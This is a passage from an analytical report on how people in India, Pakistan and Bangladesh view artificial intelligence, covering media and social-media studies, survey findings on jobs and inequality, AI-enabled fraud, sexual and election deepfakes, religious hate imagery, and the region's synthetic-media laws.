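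*Positive Discourse Analysis of Media Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* covers 15 articles from outlets including The News, The Week and the BBC. It examines how writers present AI favourably, so it can't show how common favourable coverage is.

### Posts on social media

The largest study of posts, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from its launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. It classified each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT and identified the users' occupations and countries. People in programming and mathematics joined the conversation early and were more positive, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The conversation grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, and few of the early enthusiasts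 changed their minds.

Approval of AI in online posts can fall without anyone changing their mind, because the mix of people posting changes. Suppose 80 of 100 programmers post favourably in December, so approval stands at 80%. If 300 teachers and copywriters join in January and 120 of them are favourable, approval falls to 50%. India has a large software industry, so people who expected to gain from AI were probably overrepresented in its early posts. If posts there become gloomier as other workers join in, that alone won't show that anyone has become more pessimistic about AI.

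*CHATGPT THROUGH INDIAN LENSES* (Jha, Seema and colleagues, 2024) reports a sentiment analysis of Indian users' tweets about ChatGPT. Sentiment analysis sorts texts by tone, so by itself it can't show whether an unhappy user fears for a job, a bank account or a child's schoolwork.

A study of posts can go wrong when the posts are collected. Women own fewer smartphones than men in all three countries, so men probably write more of the posts, and a search in English misses most people who write in other languages. Searching for the letters "AI" doesn't solve the language problem. Many people type Urdu and Hindi in the Latin alphabet, where "ai" is also a common spelling of a word for "came", so the search also returns unrelated posts such as *bijli ai* ("the electricity is back").

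Latin-letter text also causes errors in the sorting. *Sentiment Analysis for Roman Urdu Text over Social Media, a Comparative Study* (2020) explains that tools built for English don't work for Urdu in either script, because spelling, grammar and vocabulary differ too much. Bangla has the same problem. For *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (2026), researchers collected the top-level comments on twelve channels over five and a half years. About a quarter were in "Banglish", Bangla in Latin letters mixed with English. Standard tools classify it poorly, and worse for some communities than for others. Because the errors are uneven, they can create apparent differences between groups where none exist. The researchers labelled comments by hand in two of their six content categories and retrained a model on them, which changed their results.

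Sarcasm is even harder for automated tools to classify. When Dawn printed a business story that included a chatbot's closing offer of further help, journalists and former ministers mocked it on X. Daily Ausaf's *Dawn faces backlash for publishing ai prompt in newspaper story* quotes the journalist Moeed Pirzada: "You need Intelligence to use AI". A tool that counts favourable words might score this as praise. A better tool would detect the mockery but might record it as hostility to AI, although the target was Dawn's editors. Another journalist, Omar Quraishi, accepted in his post that reporters use AI and objected only to the carelessness.

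Giving the model more context can help with this. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) studies Facebook and YouTube comments on the July Uprising, the protests that brought down Bangladesh's government in 2024. The researchers gave the model each comment with the news post it replied to, and told it in Bengali to allow for sarcasm, slang, emoji and mixed Bengali and English. A study of how people talk about AI could do the same, but Bengali speakers would still need to check a sample by hand.

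Counting posts can also mislead. If 200 of 1,000 posts repeat one agency headline about job losses, a single editor's choice adds 20 percentage points to the share of posts about jobs. Bots can distort the count in the same way to promote a product or a political party. Removing duplicates and counting each account once both help. In the ChatGPT study, the average user wrote 2.4 tweets, so counting tweets gives more weight to people who tweet more often.

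The Bangladeshi studies of YouTube and the uprising are about other subjects, so they don't show which AI risks people in Bangladesh post about. Findings from India can't fill this gap because the languages, newspapers and politics are different.

### Differences from the surveys

Fraud, fakes and surveillance come up more in Indian newspapers than in the general survey questions on excitement and concern, which name no particular harm. National progress and technological leadership also come up more in the newspapers, because surveys mostly ask people about their own feelings and daily lives. In Pakistan, columnists wrote about courts and the armed forces, which the general questions also leave out.

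Job losses seem less prominent in print than in surveys. Nearly half of the Indians who gave Pew a view expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 28.9% of the Indian articles that reported a harm mentioned anything in the socioeconomic and environmental category, which includes job losses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Pew asked people for a prediction, whereas editors chose what to cover. The gap could mean that people worry about jobs mainly when someone raises the subject, or that English-language newspapers give little coverage to the workers most at risk.

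Religion hardly appears in these studies, partly because of how researchers sort the texts. The MIT list has no category for offence to religion, so a model would have to classify such a complaint as toxic content or "other". The Pakistani study had no religious frame either, although the risks it found in the columns include religious unrest caused by misinformation. Topic modelling could avoid this problem because it groups words that tend to occur together, without a fixed list of subjects. *AI anxiety?*, by Wang, Downey and Yang, applied it to nine British, Chinese and Indian newspapers. It would be a better way to find religious worries in Urdu, Hindi and Bangla posts.

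The Indian figures also don't separate loss of control from other problems. They group it with ordinary malfunctions and opaque decisions, and the whole category appears in 14.8% of the articles that report a harm, so the share that mentions people losing control of AI must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Pakistani columns mentioned "catastrophic risks" and AI surpassing the human mind, but Abbas and Ashfaq give no count. None of these newspaper counts goes past October 2024, more than a year before New Delhi hosted the AI summit, so they can't show whether either subject has become more common since.

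## Jobs and inequality

Indians are less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, but unusually likely to worry about their own jobs. Both findings may be right, because the surveys asked different people different questions. The few survey results for Pakistan need careful interpretation, and there are more forecasts than polls for Bangladesh.

### Expectations for the whole country

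In Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, 29% of Indian adults expected AI to reduce jobs over the next 20 years, well below the median of 46%, according to Business Standard. Part of the difference is that more Indians were unsure (35%, against a median of 25%), but more Indians also expected AI to increase jobs (21%, against 9%).

АПН reports that Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. This implies that in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, at least as many people expected AI to destroy jobs as to create them. Both groups could still be small, for example 20% each, with everyone else unsure or expecting little change.

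In India, 33% of those under 35 and 30% of those aged 35 to 49 expected fewer jobs, compared with only 20% of those aged 50 and over. Younger people were also more pessimistic in countries as different as Canada, France, Indonesia and Malaysia, according to The News International, so the reason is probably not specific to India. The 20-year horizon may partly explain the age gap, since young people will spend those years looking for work and building careers, while many people over 50 will have retired. Young Indians have also heard somewhat more about AI. In 2025, 19% of those aged 18 to 34 had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% of all adults, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*.

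### Worry about one's own job

Questions about people's own jobs produce much higher figures in India. In Ipsos's 2026 online survey, 58% of Indian respondents thought AI could replace their role within five years, and 78% expected it to change how they work. But 65% also thought AI would improve the national economy. Ipsos (2026) concludes that Indian internet users focus more on the opportunities than on lost jobs. That conclusion is generous, given that most respondents thought AI could take their job, but their answers are compatible. A software tester in Pune may believe that India will gain from AI while her own job prospects suffer. Or she may expect AI to take over testing and hope to move to better work.

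Other surveys of Indians who are online or employed give very different estimates of how many think AI might replace their jobs. In June, S&P Global (2026) reported that two thirds of internet-using adults surveyed in India and South Korea thought so, compared with about half in China and the United States. In a survey by ADP, a payroll company, only 17% of Indian employees did, according to Lokmat Times' *India ranks 2nd in optimism on AI's impact on jobs globally* (2025). In the same survey, 34% felt strongly that AI would affect their jobs for the better, a higher share than in any other country except Egypt. ADP probably counted only people who felt strongly that they would lose their jobs, while S&P Global counted everyone who thought it possible, since opinion can't have changed that much in under a year.

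Personal worry in the region was already high in 2023, when 51% of urban Indians told Ipsos that AI was likely to replace their current job (MediaNews4U, 2023). The rise to 58% may be real, but Ipsos has changed its Indian sample since. In a 21-country survey by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute in late 2023, 36% of Indians and 31% of Pakistanis said they would definitely lose their job to a machine, compared with 18% of Americans and 5% of Japanese, according to AIgazine's *AI job replacement fears around the globe*. The question covered the next decade and any "computer or machine", as Voronoi's *Will AI Replace Jobs?* explains, so people worried about other machines, such as power looms, could also have said yes. The survey is now too old to describe current opinion.

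For Pakistan the most recent result comes from the Gallup International Association, which has no connection with the American company Gallup. It surveyed 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that only 13% of Pakistanis were worried about AI replacing their jobs. But 52% of respondents had no paid work and nearly 26% gave no answer. Only 23% of adults both had a job and said how they felt about it:

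- Worried: 6% very + 7% somewhat = 13%
- Not worried: 2% not worried + 8% not worried at all = 10%
- Worried, as a share of those who answered: 13 ÷ 23 = 57%

Among working Pakistanis who gave an opinion, 57% were worried. That figure is based on about 230 people from a sample of about 1,000, and the missing answers create more uncertainty than the sampling error. If everyone who gave no answer had a job, the worried share of workers could be anywhere from 27% (13 ÷ 49) to 80% (39 ÷ 49). The question also left out people without paid work, many of them women who keep house or work unpaid on family land. A woman whose household lives on her son's salary, for example, has good reason to worry about his job, but the survey recorded only that she had no job herself.

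Gallup International also calculates a net score for each country by subtracting the share of people who are unworried from the share who are worried. India scored +40, second only to the Philippines at +61. Pakistan's figures give +3, while Sweden scored −44. By income group, worry was highest in low-income economies (+7) and lowest in high-income ones (−20). Pew, by contrast, found that pessimism about jobs generally rose with national income.

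The difference between the questions can explain much of this. Pew asked what would happen to jobs in the whole country, while Gallup International asked whether people were worried about their own. A Swedish accountant may be sure that AI will cut jobs but worry little about losing hers, because she can count on unemployment benefit and retraining. A data-entry clerk in Patna may think the danger smaller but worry more because he has no such support. Gallup International found that people with insecure finances were more likely to see AI as a threat to their jobs, which fits this explanation. The difference in questions can't explain everything, because Indian figures were also high when S&P Global asked only whether people thought they could lose their jobs. Interviewing methods may also contribute, since Gallup International interviewed people online in 37 of its 61 countries.

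### Which jobs AI can do

Whether these worries are well founded depends partly on the work people do. Economists give occupations two scores to assess this. Exposure measures how much the skills an occupation requires overlap with what generative AI can do. Complementarity measures how essential people are likely to remain in an occupation even though AI can do much of the work. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* applies both to 583 occupations. An occupation counts as exposed if its exposure score is above the median for all occupations, and an exposed occupation counts as complementary if its complementarity score is also above the median.

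| | Share of jobs in South Asia | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | 78% | Farmers, factory workers, firefighters |
| High exposure, high complementarity | 15% | Doctors, teachers, lawyers |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 7% | Call-centre agents, secretaries, application programmers |

Nepal has the lowest exposure to AI in the region, and Bhutan and Sri Lanka, with their better-educated workforces, have the highest. About 70% of South Asia's exposed jobs are complementary to AI, compared with 48% in developing countries generally.

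The exposure scores rank jobs by how early AI is likely to affect them, so the 7% is not a forecast of job losses. An occupation counts as exposed if it scores above the median, which means that half of all occupations would count as exposed whether AI could do a tenth of their work or nearly all of it. The scores also draw on research from 2023, when chatbots could write short pieces of code but could not do a day of a programmer's work. As AI improves, the same 7% of jobs may face a much greater threat, and some complementary jobs may also be threatened.

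Other studies use different definitions but also find that poorer countries are less exposed. The World Bank's flagship report for 2026 estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries (Himal Press, *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones*, 2026). The shares of jobs in which AI could meaningfully raise productivity are much closer, at 16.2% in developing countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. A study by the ILO and the World Bank found that generative AI could affect 30 to 32% of employment in high-income countries and 1 to 15% in low-income ones (Dawn, 2026).

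IANS's *Automation, AI to likely disrupt 40 pc of Bangladesh's jobs* (2026) gives a much larger figure for Bangladesh, where around 40% of the workforce could face disruption. But this figure covers automation of every kind and reflects the country's labour-intensive factories. Generative AI produces text, images and code, so it can't sew clothes. A machine that sewed them cheaply would threaten garment workers' jobs, but it would be a different technology with its own timetable. "Disruption" can also mean that a job changes without disappearing. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show how many Bangladeshis could lose their jobs to AI.

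The Ipsos panel's fears exceed measured exposure, even after allowing for who is on the panel. If every working member of the Indian panel had an exposed job, and those jobs resembled exposed jobs across South Asia, about 30% would have low complementarity. That is roughly half the 58% who thought AI could replace them. The panel may include a larger share of programmers and clerks than exposed workers across South Asia do, or its members may expect AI to become much more capable than the models of 2023, as it has so far.

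### Outsourcing and entry-level hiring

Most of the risk to South Asian jobs is in a small group of office jobs, many of which serve customers abroad. Suppose an American bank pays $6 for each call handled in Ohio and $2 for each call handled in Hyderabad. If an AI system can handle a call for 50 cents, the Hyderabad firm would have to cut its price by three quarters to compete. Cheap labour, the main reason for sending the work to India, would then matter little. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, warns that lower-income countries could lose their advantage in services in this way without gaining AI industries of their own. It considers India better placed because India can build AI into its existing industries.

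Slow adoption of AI at home does little to protect these workers, because the bank in the example decides in America whether to replace the agents in Hyderabad. In early 2026, 15.4% of working-age people in developing countries used generative AI, compared with 27.5% in developed ones, and the gap was growing, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). But workers in vulnerable jobs are often already online, even in poor countries, so losses could come quickly, according to the ILO and World Bank study. Many of these jobs are clerical and administrative posts that have given women and young people a way into decent work.

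Job advertisements offer some evidence that hiring has already slowed. The World Bank used a database of 28 million listings from the research firm Lightcast to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In simplified form, its model is:

log of listings = *b* × (exposure × after November 2022) + occupation effect + month effect

The occupation effect removes lasting differences between occupations, such as firms always advertising for more programmers than proofreaders. The month effect removes changes that all occupations share. The coefficient *b* measures how much further listings fell, or how much less they grew, in more exposed occupations. The fall was concentrated in jobs with low complementarity, including software developers, call-centre agents, accountants and proofreaders. Demand for call-centre agents fell 24% relative to demand for machine operators.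 Listings for lawyers, teachers and architects, who are exposed but complementary, moved much like those for less exposed jobs.

AI probably did not cause the whole decline. The World Bank reports that it began immediately after ChatGPT's release, but few companies could have bought, tested and installed a replacement for their call-centre staff so soon. Technology firms around the world were also cutting back at the time, because interest rates had risen and they had hired heavily during the pandemic. Controlling for the month can't remove the effect of a slump that hit software harder than other work. Law firms and schools had not been through the same hiring boom, which could also explain why demand for lawyers and teachers was steadier. The data show a real slowdown in advertised hiring for routine office jobs, but not how much of it AI caused. They also miss most informal work, which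 employers seldom advertise online.

Company announcements are not strong evidence of whether AI is causing job losses. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT firm, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause. A firm in this position has reasons to play down AI's role to employees and to play it up to investors.

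New jobs are also appearing. The share of South Asian job listings related to AI rose from 2.9% to 6.5% between January 2023 and March 2025. In its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), the Indian government's think tank, NITI Aayog, expects demand for prompt engineers, AI architects and researchers who build new models. These jobs may suit some experienced programmers, but they are little help to a 22-year-old with an ordinary degree who would once have started on a help desk. The effect on entry-level hiring could therefore be worse than the effect on total employment. The World Bank identifies young workers with a moderate education, especially those in IT and business services, as vulnerable.

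### The gap between rich and poor

Indians are less certain about inequality than about jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, 23% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, 12% expected it to narrow the gap, 21% expected little difference and 39% were unsure. The share expecting a wider gap was 5 points below the median of 28% across the countries surveyed, while the share pessimistic about jobs was 17 points below the median.

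Pakistan had the highest share of people expecting AI to narrow the gap, at 24%, according to АПН's summary of the Pew results. In most countries the share was no more than 10%. But АПН also reports that in every country more people expected AI to widen the gap than to narrow it, so at least about a quarter of Pakistanis must have expected it to widen. Pakistanis therefore seem to be divided on the question, with roughly half or more expecting a change in one direction or the other, compared with 35% in India.

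Either view is reasonable. Exposed jobs account for 22% of jobs in South Asia but 42% of wages, so the average exposed job pays about 2.6 times as much as the average unexposed one. If AI mostly pushed down the pay of programmers and accountants, wages would become more equal, but farm labourers would be no richer and much of the money saved would go to company owners, many of them abroad. If AI mostly made doctors, lawyers and managers more productive, their pay would move further ahead of everyone else's. By the World Bank's classification, AI could complement twice as many of the exposed jobs as it could replace, which makes a wider gap between wage earners somewhat more likely.

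Cheap expertise could also reduce inequality. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes tools that identify a crop disease from a photograph and run mostly on the phone itself, so that farmers in remote areas can use them. It also notes that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while developers have far less text for training models in many languages of poorer countries. A lawyer in Karachi who works in English can therefore benefit from AI sooner than a farmer who speaks only Sindhi, even if the farmer has more to gain from good advice.

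### Why fewer people in poorer countries expect job losses

Pew found that people in poorer countries are less likely to expect AI to destroy jobs. This may be because they have heard less about AI, or because they do work that AI can't yet do.

Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, points to awareness as an explanation, according to The News International. Most of the gap between India and the United States remains when unsure people are left out, so awareness can't explain the whole gap just by leading unsure people to form opinions. If it explains the rest, it must also change the minds of people who already have a view. That is possible in India, where many people gave Pew a view on jobs without having said they had heard of AI.

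Exposure to AI also fits the broad pattern, since AI threatens about three times as large a share of jobs in high-income countries as in developing ones. But exposure explains personal worry less well. Across its 61 countries, Gallup International found more worry among people with less education (a net score of +1) than among people with more (−14), even though AI can do more of the work that university graduates do. Some less-educated workers may have been thinking of robots, but many probably worry because they could not get by if they lost their job for any reason.

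Online surveys cannot show whether Indians are calmer than Americans about their jobs because they know less about AI or because fewer of them do office work that AI can take over. Indians who answer these surveys have heard more about AI than other Indians, but they also do more of that office work. The survey results also differ. In S&P Global's survey, Indian internet users were more worried about their jobs than American ones, which suggests that Indians would be no calmer than Americans if they knew as much about AI. But GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that a June poll by the research firm Public First found especially acute concern about white-collar and entry-level jobs in advanced economies, with India among the most optimistic countries.

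A better test would compare people within one country by both occupation and awareness. Farmers who have heard a lot about AI should be more pessimistic than clerks who have heard little if awareness matters more, and less pessimistic if job exposure to AI matters more. A weaker test would compare Sri Lankans with Indians who have heard as much about AI. Jobs in Sri Lanka are more exposed than those in most neighbouring countries, so Sri Lankans should be more pessimistic if exposure drives opinion.

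The explanations also lead to different predictions.

| | If low awareness keeps expectations of job loss down | If low exposure keeps them down |
|---|---|---|
| What would raise them | News, conversation and people's own use of AI | Layoffs and fewer vacancies |
| Whose views would change first | People who have heard little, such as villagers and older people | Programmers, call-centre agents, clerks and new graduates |
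| When | Soon after awareness rises, even if employment holds up | As AI spreads through offices, and much later on farms |

Awareness of AI has not risen quickly in India so far. BOOM reports that 46% of adults had heard at least a little about AI in 2025, and Pew's figure for 2026 was 42%. The drop may reflect differences between the samples, but a rapid rise would still have shown up. In Pakistan, only 15% of people have used AI tools, according to a Gallup survey reported by CW Pakistan. If awareness is what changes opinion, most of the change is still to come.

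Both explanations probably hold, but awareness can change much faster than the kind of work people do. If an Indian IT company publicly blamed a large round of layoffs on AI, the news would reach hundreds of millions of people through television and WhatsApp, nearly all of them in jobs that AI had not affected. If a call-centre agent in Gurugram lost her job, her parents' village would hear about it within a month. Some of these people would still have a direct stake, because agents like her often send part of their salary to their parents.

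## Fraud, deepfakes and hate content

People can lose money or their reputation to AI without using it themselves. In South Asia this happens mainly through voice-cloning fraud, fake sexual images, election deepfakes, and pictures that stir up hatred between religious communities. Counts of all four are poor because police record the offence but seldom whether the offender used AI. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have laws against these harms, but their governments have also used cyber laws against critics.

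### Voice clones and impersonation

A few seconds of speech from a social media video can be enough for a fraudster to clone a voice. Software picks out what makes the voice recognisable and applies it to any words the fraudster types. The fraudster can then ring the speaker's mother, play her a plea for help after an accident in the cloned voice, and tell her where to send money. Fraudsters also make video adverts in which a famous businessman or a minister seems to recommend an investment scheme.

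India's home ministry told parliament that Indians reported losing ₹228 billion (about $2.7 billion) to online fraud of all kinds in 2024, three times as much as in 2023. Nobody knows how much of this involved AI, and some of the most costly frauds don't require it. In a "digital arrest", for example, a caller dressed as a police officer keeps the victim on a video call for hours until they pay to avoid jail. The ministry counted about 124,000 digital arrests and related crimes in 2024, with losses of ₹19 billion.

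The best-known surveys of AI fraud in India come from McAfee, which sells security software and so benefits commercially when people worry about fraud. In 2023 it reported that 47% of Indian adults had experienced AI voice fraud or knew someone who had. A single fraud can be counted many times in that figure, because the victim's friends can also answer yes. McAfee's 2024 survey covered 7,000 consumers in seven countries, according to Eastern Mirror's *1 In 4 Indians Came Across Political Content That Turned Out To Be Deepfake* (2024). About 64% of Indian respondents said AI had made online scams harder to spot, 57% had seen a recording or image of a celebrity and thought it was real, and 31% had lost money to a scam.

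The last figure can't hold for Indian internet users in general. Suppose it refers only to the people who had believed a celebrity fake:

- Share who lost money: 57% × 31% = 18%
- Out of 800 million internet users: about 140 million victims

Indians reported about 3.6 million financial frauds in 2024. Many victims never complain, and the survey may have counted losses from earlier years, but these are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap between the survey's figure and the number reported. For Pakistan, there is better evidence of worry from GSMA, which found that scams or fraud put off about a third of mobile internet users, though it did not ask about AI.

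### Sexual images made without consent

The offender starts with an ordinary photograph of a woman, perhaps from a wedding album or a work profile. He uses a "nudify" app to replace her clothes with a generated naked body, or a face-swapping tool to put her face into a pornographic video. He may post the result, or threaten to send it to her family unless she pays him or sends real nude pictures.

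Helplines give the best counts. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims of online abuse, reported in 2025 that about a tenth of the hundreds of cases its helpline received involved AI-made images. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation's helpline took 3,171 new complaints in 2024, but these cover all kinds of online harassment. Both groups hear only from people who know about them and dare to call, so their figures are a minimum.

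Many families in all three countries treat a woman's sexual reputation as a matter of honour for the whole household, so even a crude fake is dangerous. In November 2023, relatives killed an 18-year-old woman in Kohistan, in north-western Pakistan, on the orders of a tribal council after a picture of her with a young man spread online. Police said the picture was doctored. It may not have been made with AI, but AI now lets anyone with a phone make a much more convincing fake.

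A woman's relatives may believe that a picture of her is fake and still feel shamed because the neighbours have seen it. An "AI-generated" label therefore protects her much less than quick removal does. In 2024 a fake sexual video of Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Pakistan's Punjab province, circulated widely. She could go to the Lahore High Court and speak about it on television, but a student in a small town can do neither if her brothers see the video first.

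In McAfee's 2024 survey, 55% of Indian respondents worried about deepfakes being used for cyberbullying, 52% for fake pornography, 49% for scams and only 27% for distorting historical facts. The order is probably more trustworthy than the percentages, because McAfee had no obvious commercial reason to want bullying and pornography ranked above scams.

### Election deepfakes

Campaigners use deepfakes to make opponents appear to say damaging things or to invent endorsements. During the state election in Bihar in late 2025, fact-checkers found fakes of senior politicians and a video in which the actor Manoj Bajpayee seemed to endorse a party, according to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*. Fakes also appear between elections. In May 2026, a video falsely showed India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, making inflammatory remarks, and the government's fact-checking unit exposed it, according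 to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Indian Minister with False Remarks* (2026).

AI-made fakes were rare at first. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages from users in Uttar Pradesh in 2023 and found AI-made content in about 1% of them. The fact-checking site BOOM examined 258 claims about India's 2024 general election, and only 12 involved AI. Outlook India reports that by the 2025 Bihar election, BOOM had concluded that synthetic media had become a central tool of disinformation. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so their counts can't show how much of what voters see is fake. The increase is still probably real, because tools for making realistic video became much better and cheaper between 2024 and 2025.

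Much political material travels through private WhatsApp chats, where researchers can see it only if users pass it on. In 2024 India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran a tipline where people could forward suspicious clips. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit warned that language differences made AI manipulation harder to tackle. McAfee found that about one in four Indians had come across political content that turned out to be a deepfake. That figure leaves out fakes that people still believe, and may include genuine clips that a politician dismissed as fake.

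In Bangladesh, fakes before the January 2024 election showed two opposition women, Rumin Farhana and Nipun Roy, in swimwear. In a conservative country, this was both a sexual and a political attack. Before the election of 12 February 2026, the most common new fakes showed invented voters. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking and research group, examined 70 AI-made campaign videos posted over eleven days in June 2025. Supporters of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami started the trend, and other parties' supporters copied it. In a typical video, an AI-generated fruit seller or rickshaw driver says which party they will vote for.

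The 70 videos drew about 23 million views, an average of some 330,000 each, though one person can account for many views. They do not depict and slander real people, so a ban on impersonation would not cover them. They mislead viewers about how many ordinary people support a party. The Election Commission's code of conduct banned the malicious use of AI, with penalties of up to six months in prison and a fine of 150,000 taka (about $1,200). The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won more than two thirds of the seats, so deepfakes are unlikely to have decided who governs, but they could have affected the results in close constituencies.

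### Images that inflame religious hatred

People can use AI to stir up hatred against a religious community without impersonating anyone. They can ask an image generator for a crowd of bearded men attacking a train, add a slogan and post it within a minute. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group based in Washington, studied 1,326 AI-made images and videos aimed at Muslims that 297 Indian accounts posted between May 2023 and May 2025. These posts received about 27 million interactions. Those that sexualised Muslim women drew the most, around 6.7 million.

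The researchers looked for accounts that spread such material, so the study can't show what share of Indian posts is hateful. Some of the interactions may have come from people objecting to the material. The study does show that the audience is large, and that fake sexual images and religious hatred overlap.

Political parties make this material too. In September 2025 the Assam branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs both the state and the country, posted an AI-made video depicting a Muslim takeover of Assam. Petitioners asked the Supreme Court to order the video's removal.

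False pictures caused religious violence long before AI. In 2012, mobs in Ramu, in south-eastern Bangladesh, burned Buddhist temples and homes because someone had linked a young Buddhist to a Facebook image of a defaced Quran. AI makes such images easier to make, but the damage also depends on whether local leaders calm the crowd and whether the police arrive in time.

Surveys are little help in judging how much targeted communities worry about this. If Ipsos's Indian panel had the same share of Muslims as the population, it would include about 140, and a result for them alone could be off by 8 percentage points either way.

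### Why Ipsos's Indian respondents seem so relaxed

In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 58% of Indian respondents expected AI to lessen the problem of online disinformation, and 73% were comfortable with realistic generated video in political adverts. Both figures seem at odds with the evidence on deepfakes. Ipsos explains in its report on India that they come from 1,000 people online in the most affluent consumer class.

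Confidence probably explains some of this. The advert question does not mention deception, and Indian parties also use generated video of their own leaders. In 2020 the BJP circulated a video in which software made the politician Manoj Tiwari appear to speak Haryanvi, a language spoken by voters the party wanted to reach. *A Critical Political Economy of Campaign Deepfakes in Indian Elections* (Sahoo, 2026) examines a deepfake that a party released as an official campaign video. Someone who has a translated speech in mind can be comfortable with generated video and still want to jail the maker of a fake endorsement. More than 90% of the panel also wanted organisations to be open about when and how they use AI.

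Because this panel knows AI so well, unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation, but its members may overestimate how well they can recognise a fake.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. To "improve" disinformation could mean to reduce it or to make it more effective. A 2025 question was also ambiguous. Ipsos reported that 62% of Indians expected AI to take over "targeting disinformation campaigns", which could mean fighting such campaigns or aiming them at voters. Apeejay News took it to mean fighting them, but respondents may have read it either way.

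The panel also tends to answer most questions favourably. About 80% said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and that they trusted it not to discriminate. The 73% for political adverts is not far below this, which fits Ipsos's finding that respondents are more cautious about AI in politics than in healthcare or finance. The 58% for disinformation is more than 20 points below that 80% level. So even these enthusiasts seem to have doubts about AI and disinformation, although the headline figure suggests the opposite. Ipsos could test this by asking whether AI will lead people to see more false information or less.

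### India's rules on synthetic media

In March 2024 India's government advised platforms to label synthetic content, but the advice was not binding, according to CNTI's *South Asia*, a review of the region's AI policies by a centre for news and technology. Binding rules came into force on 20 February 2026. They cover audio and visual material that a computer has made or altered so that it looks real and viewers would probably take it for a real person or event. They exclude text and routine editing such as colour correction.

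Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a summary on a government information site, sets out the duties. A large social media platform must:

1. ask users, before they post, whether the material is synthetic;
2. check their answers by technical means, such as detection software;
3. label synthetic material clearly;
4. remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official;
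5. remove nudity, sexual acts and impersonation within two hours of a complaint.

The old deadlines for the last two were 36 and 24 hours, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Services that let people make synthetic media must also embed identifying data where technically feasible and try to block unlawful content. During elections, the Election Commission requires parties to label their own synthetic material and remove deepfakes within three hours of learning of them.

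The rules set no fixed fine for platforms. A platform that breaks them can lose "safe harbour", its legal immunity for what users post, and may then have to answer in court for a user's deepfake. Users who break the rules can lose their accounts and, where the law allows, the platform may give their identity to the victim. They can also face prosecution under older laws. Cheating by impersonation online carries up to three years in prison, and publishing sexually explicit material up to five on a first conviction. The ministry wrote the rules in some haste, citing the code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code. The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected the mistake six days after the rules took effect.

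These duties address some harms better than others. The two-hour deadline can help a woman whose picture is on Instagram. Labels do not help a mother who gets a call in her son's cloned voice, because no platform publishes the call. A hateful cartoon-style picture needs no label because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but it can still break the criminal law on promoting enmity between religious groups.

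Detection software is the weakest part of the system. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), a critique by a human rights group that works with video, reports that current tools make many errors in both directions. Even a fairly good tool would often be wrong. Suppose users post a million videos, 5% of them synthetic, and the tool detects 90% of the synthetic ones but also flags 5% of the real ones:

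- Synthetic videos flagged: 50,000 × 90% = 45,000
- Real videos flagged: 950,000 × 5% = 47,500

More than half of the flagged videos would be genuine. If one of them showed police beating a protester, the flag would help the police dismiss it. WITNESS would rather AI tool developers embedded a secure record of how each file was made, in an open format that every platform can read. A criminal could use a tool that adds no such record, so platforms would still need some detection.

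### The laws in Pakistan and Bangladesh

Pakistan relies on its Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) of 2016, which parliament amended in January 2025. Bangladesh's interim government replaced the country's cyber law by ordinance in May 2025. Under the constitution, an ordinance lapses 30 days after it comes before parliament unless parliament enacts it, so the new law would survive only if the parliament elected in February 2026 enacted it. The table gives the ordinance's terms, and all penalties are maximums.

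| | India | Pakistan | Bangladesh, 2025 ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duty to label synthetic media | Yes | No | No |
| Main deadline | Platforms remove material within 3 hours of an order, or 2 hours of some complaints | A regulator rules on complaints about false information within 24 hours | Officials who block content seek a court's approval within 3 days |
| Sexual images | 5 years and ₹1 million | 5 years and 5 million Pakistani rupees | 2 years and 1 million taka; 5 years and 2 million taka if the victim is a woman or a child |
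| Inciting religious hatred | 3 years | 7 years | 2 years and 1 million taka |

PECA has banned putting a person's face on a sexually explicit image since 2016, so victims of face swaps can use it, though lawyers could dispute whether it covers an image generated entirely by AI. The 2025 amendment introduced a prison term of up to three years for knowingly spreading false information likely to cause fear, panic or disorder. That covers a dangerous deepfake, but it could also cover a news report that a minister calls false. The Bangladeshi ordinance dropped several broad speech offences of this kind and explicitly covers crimes committed with AI.

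### Use against critics

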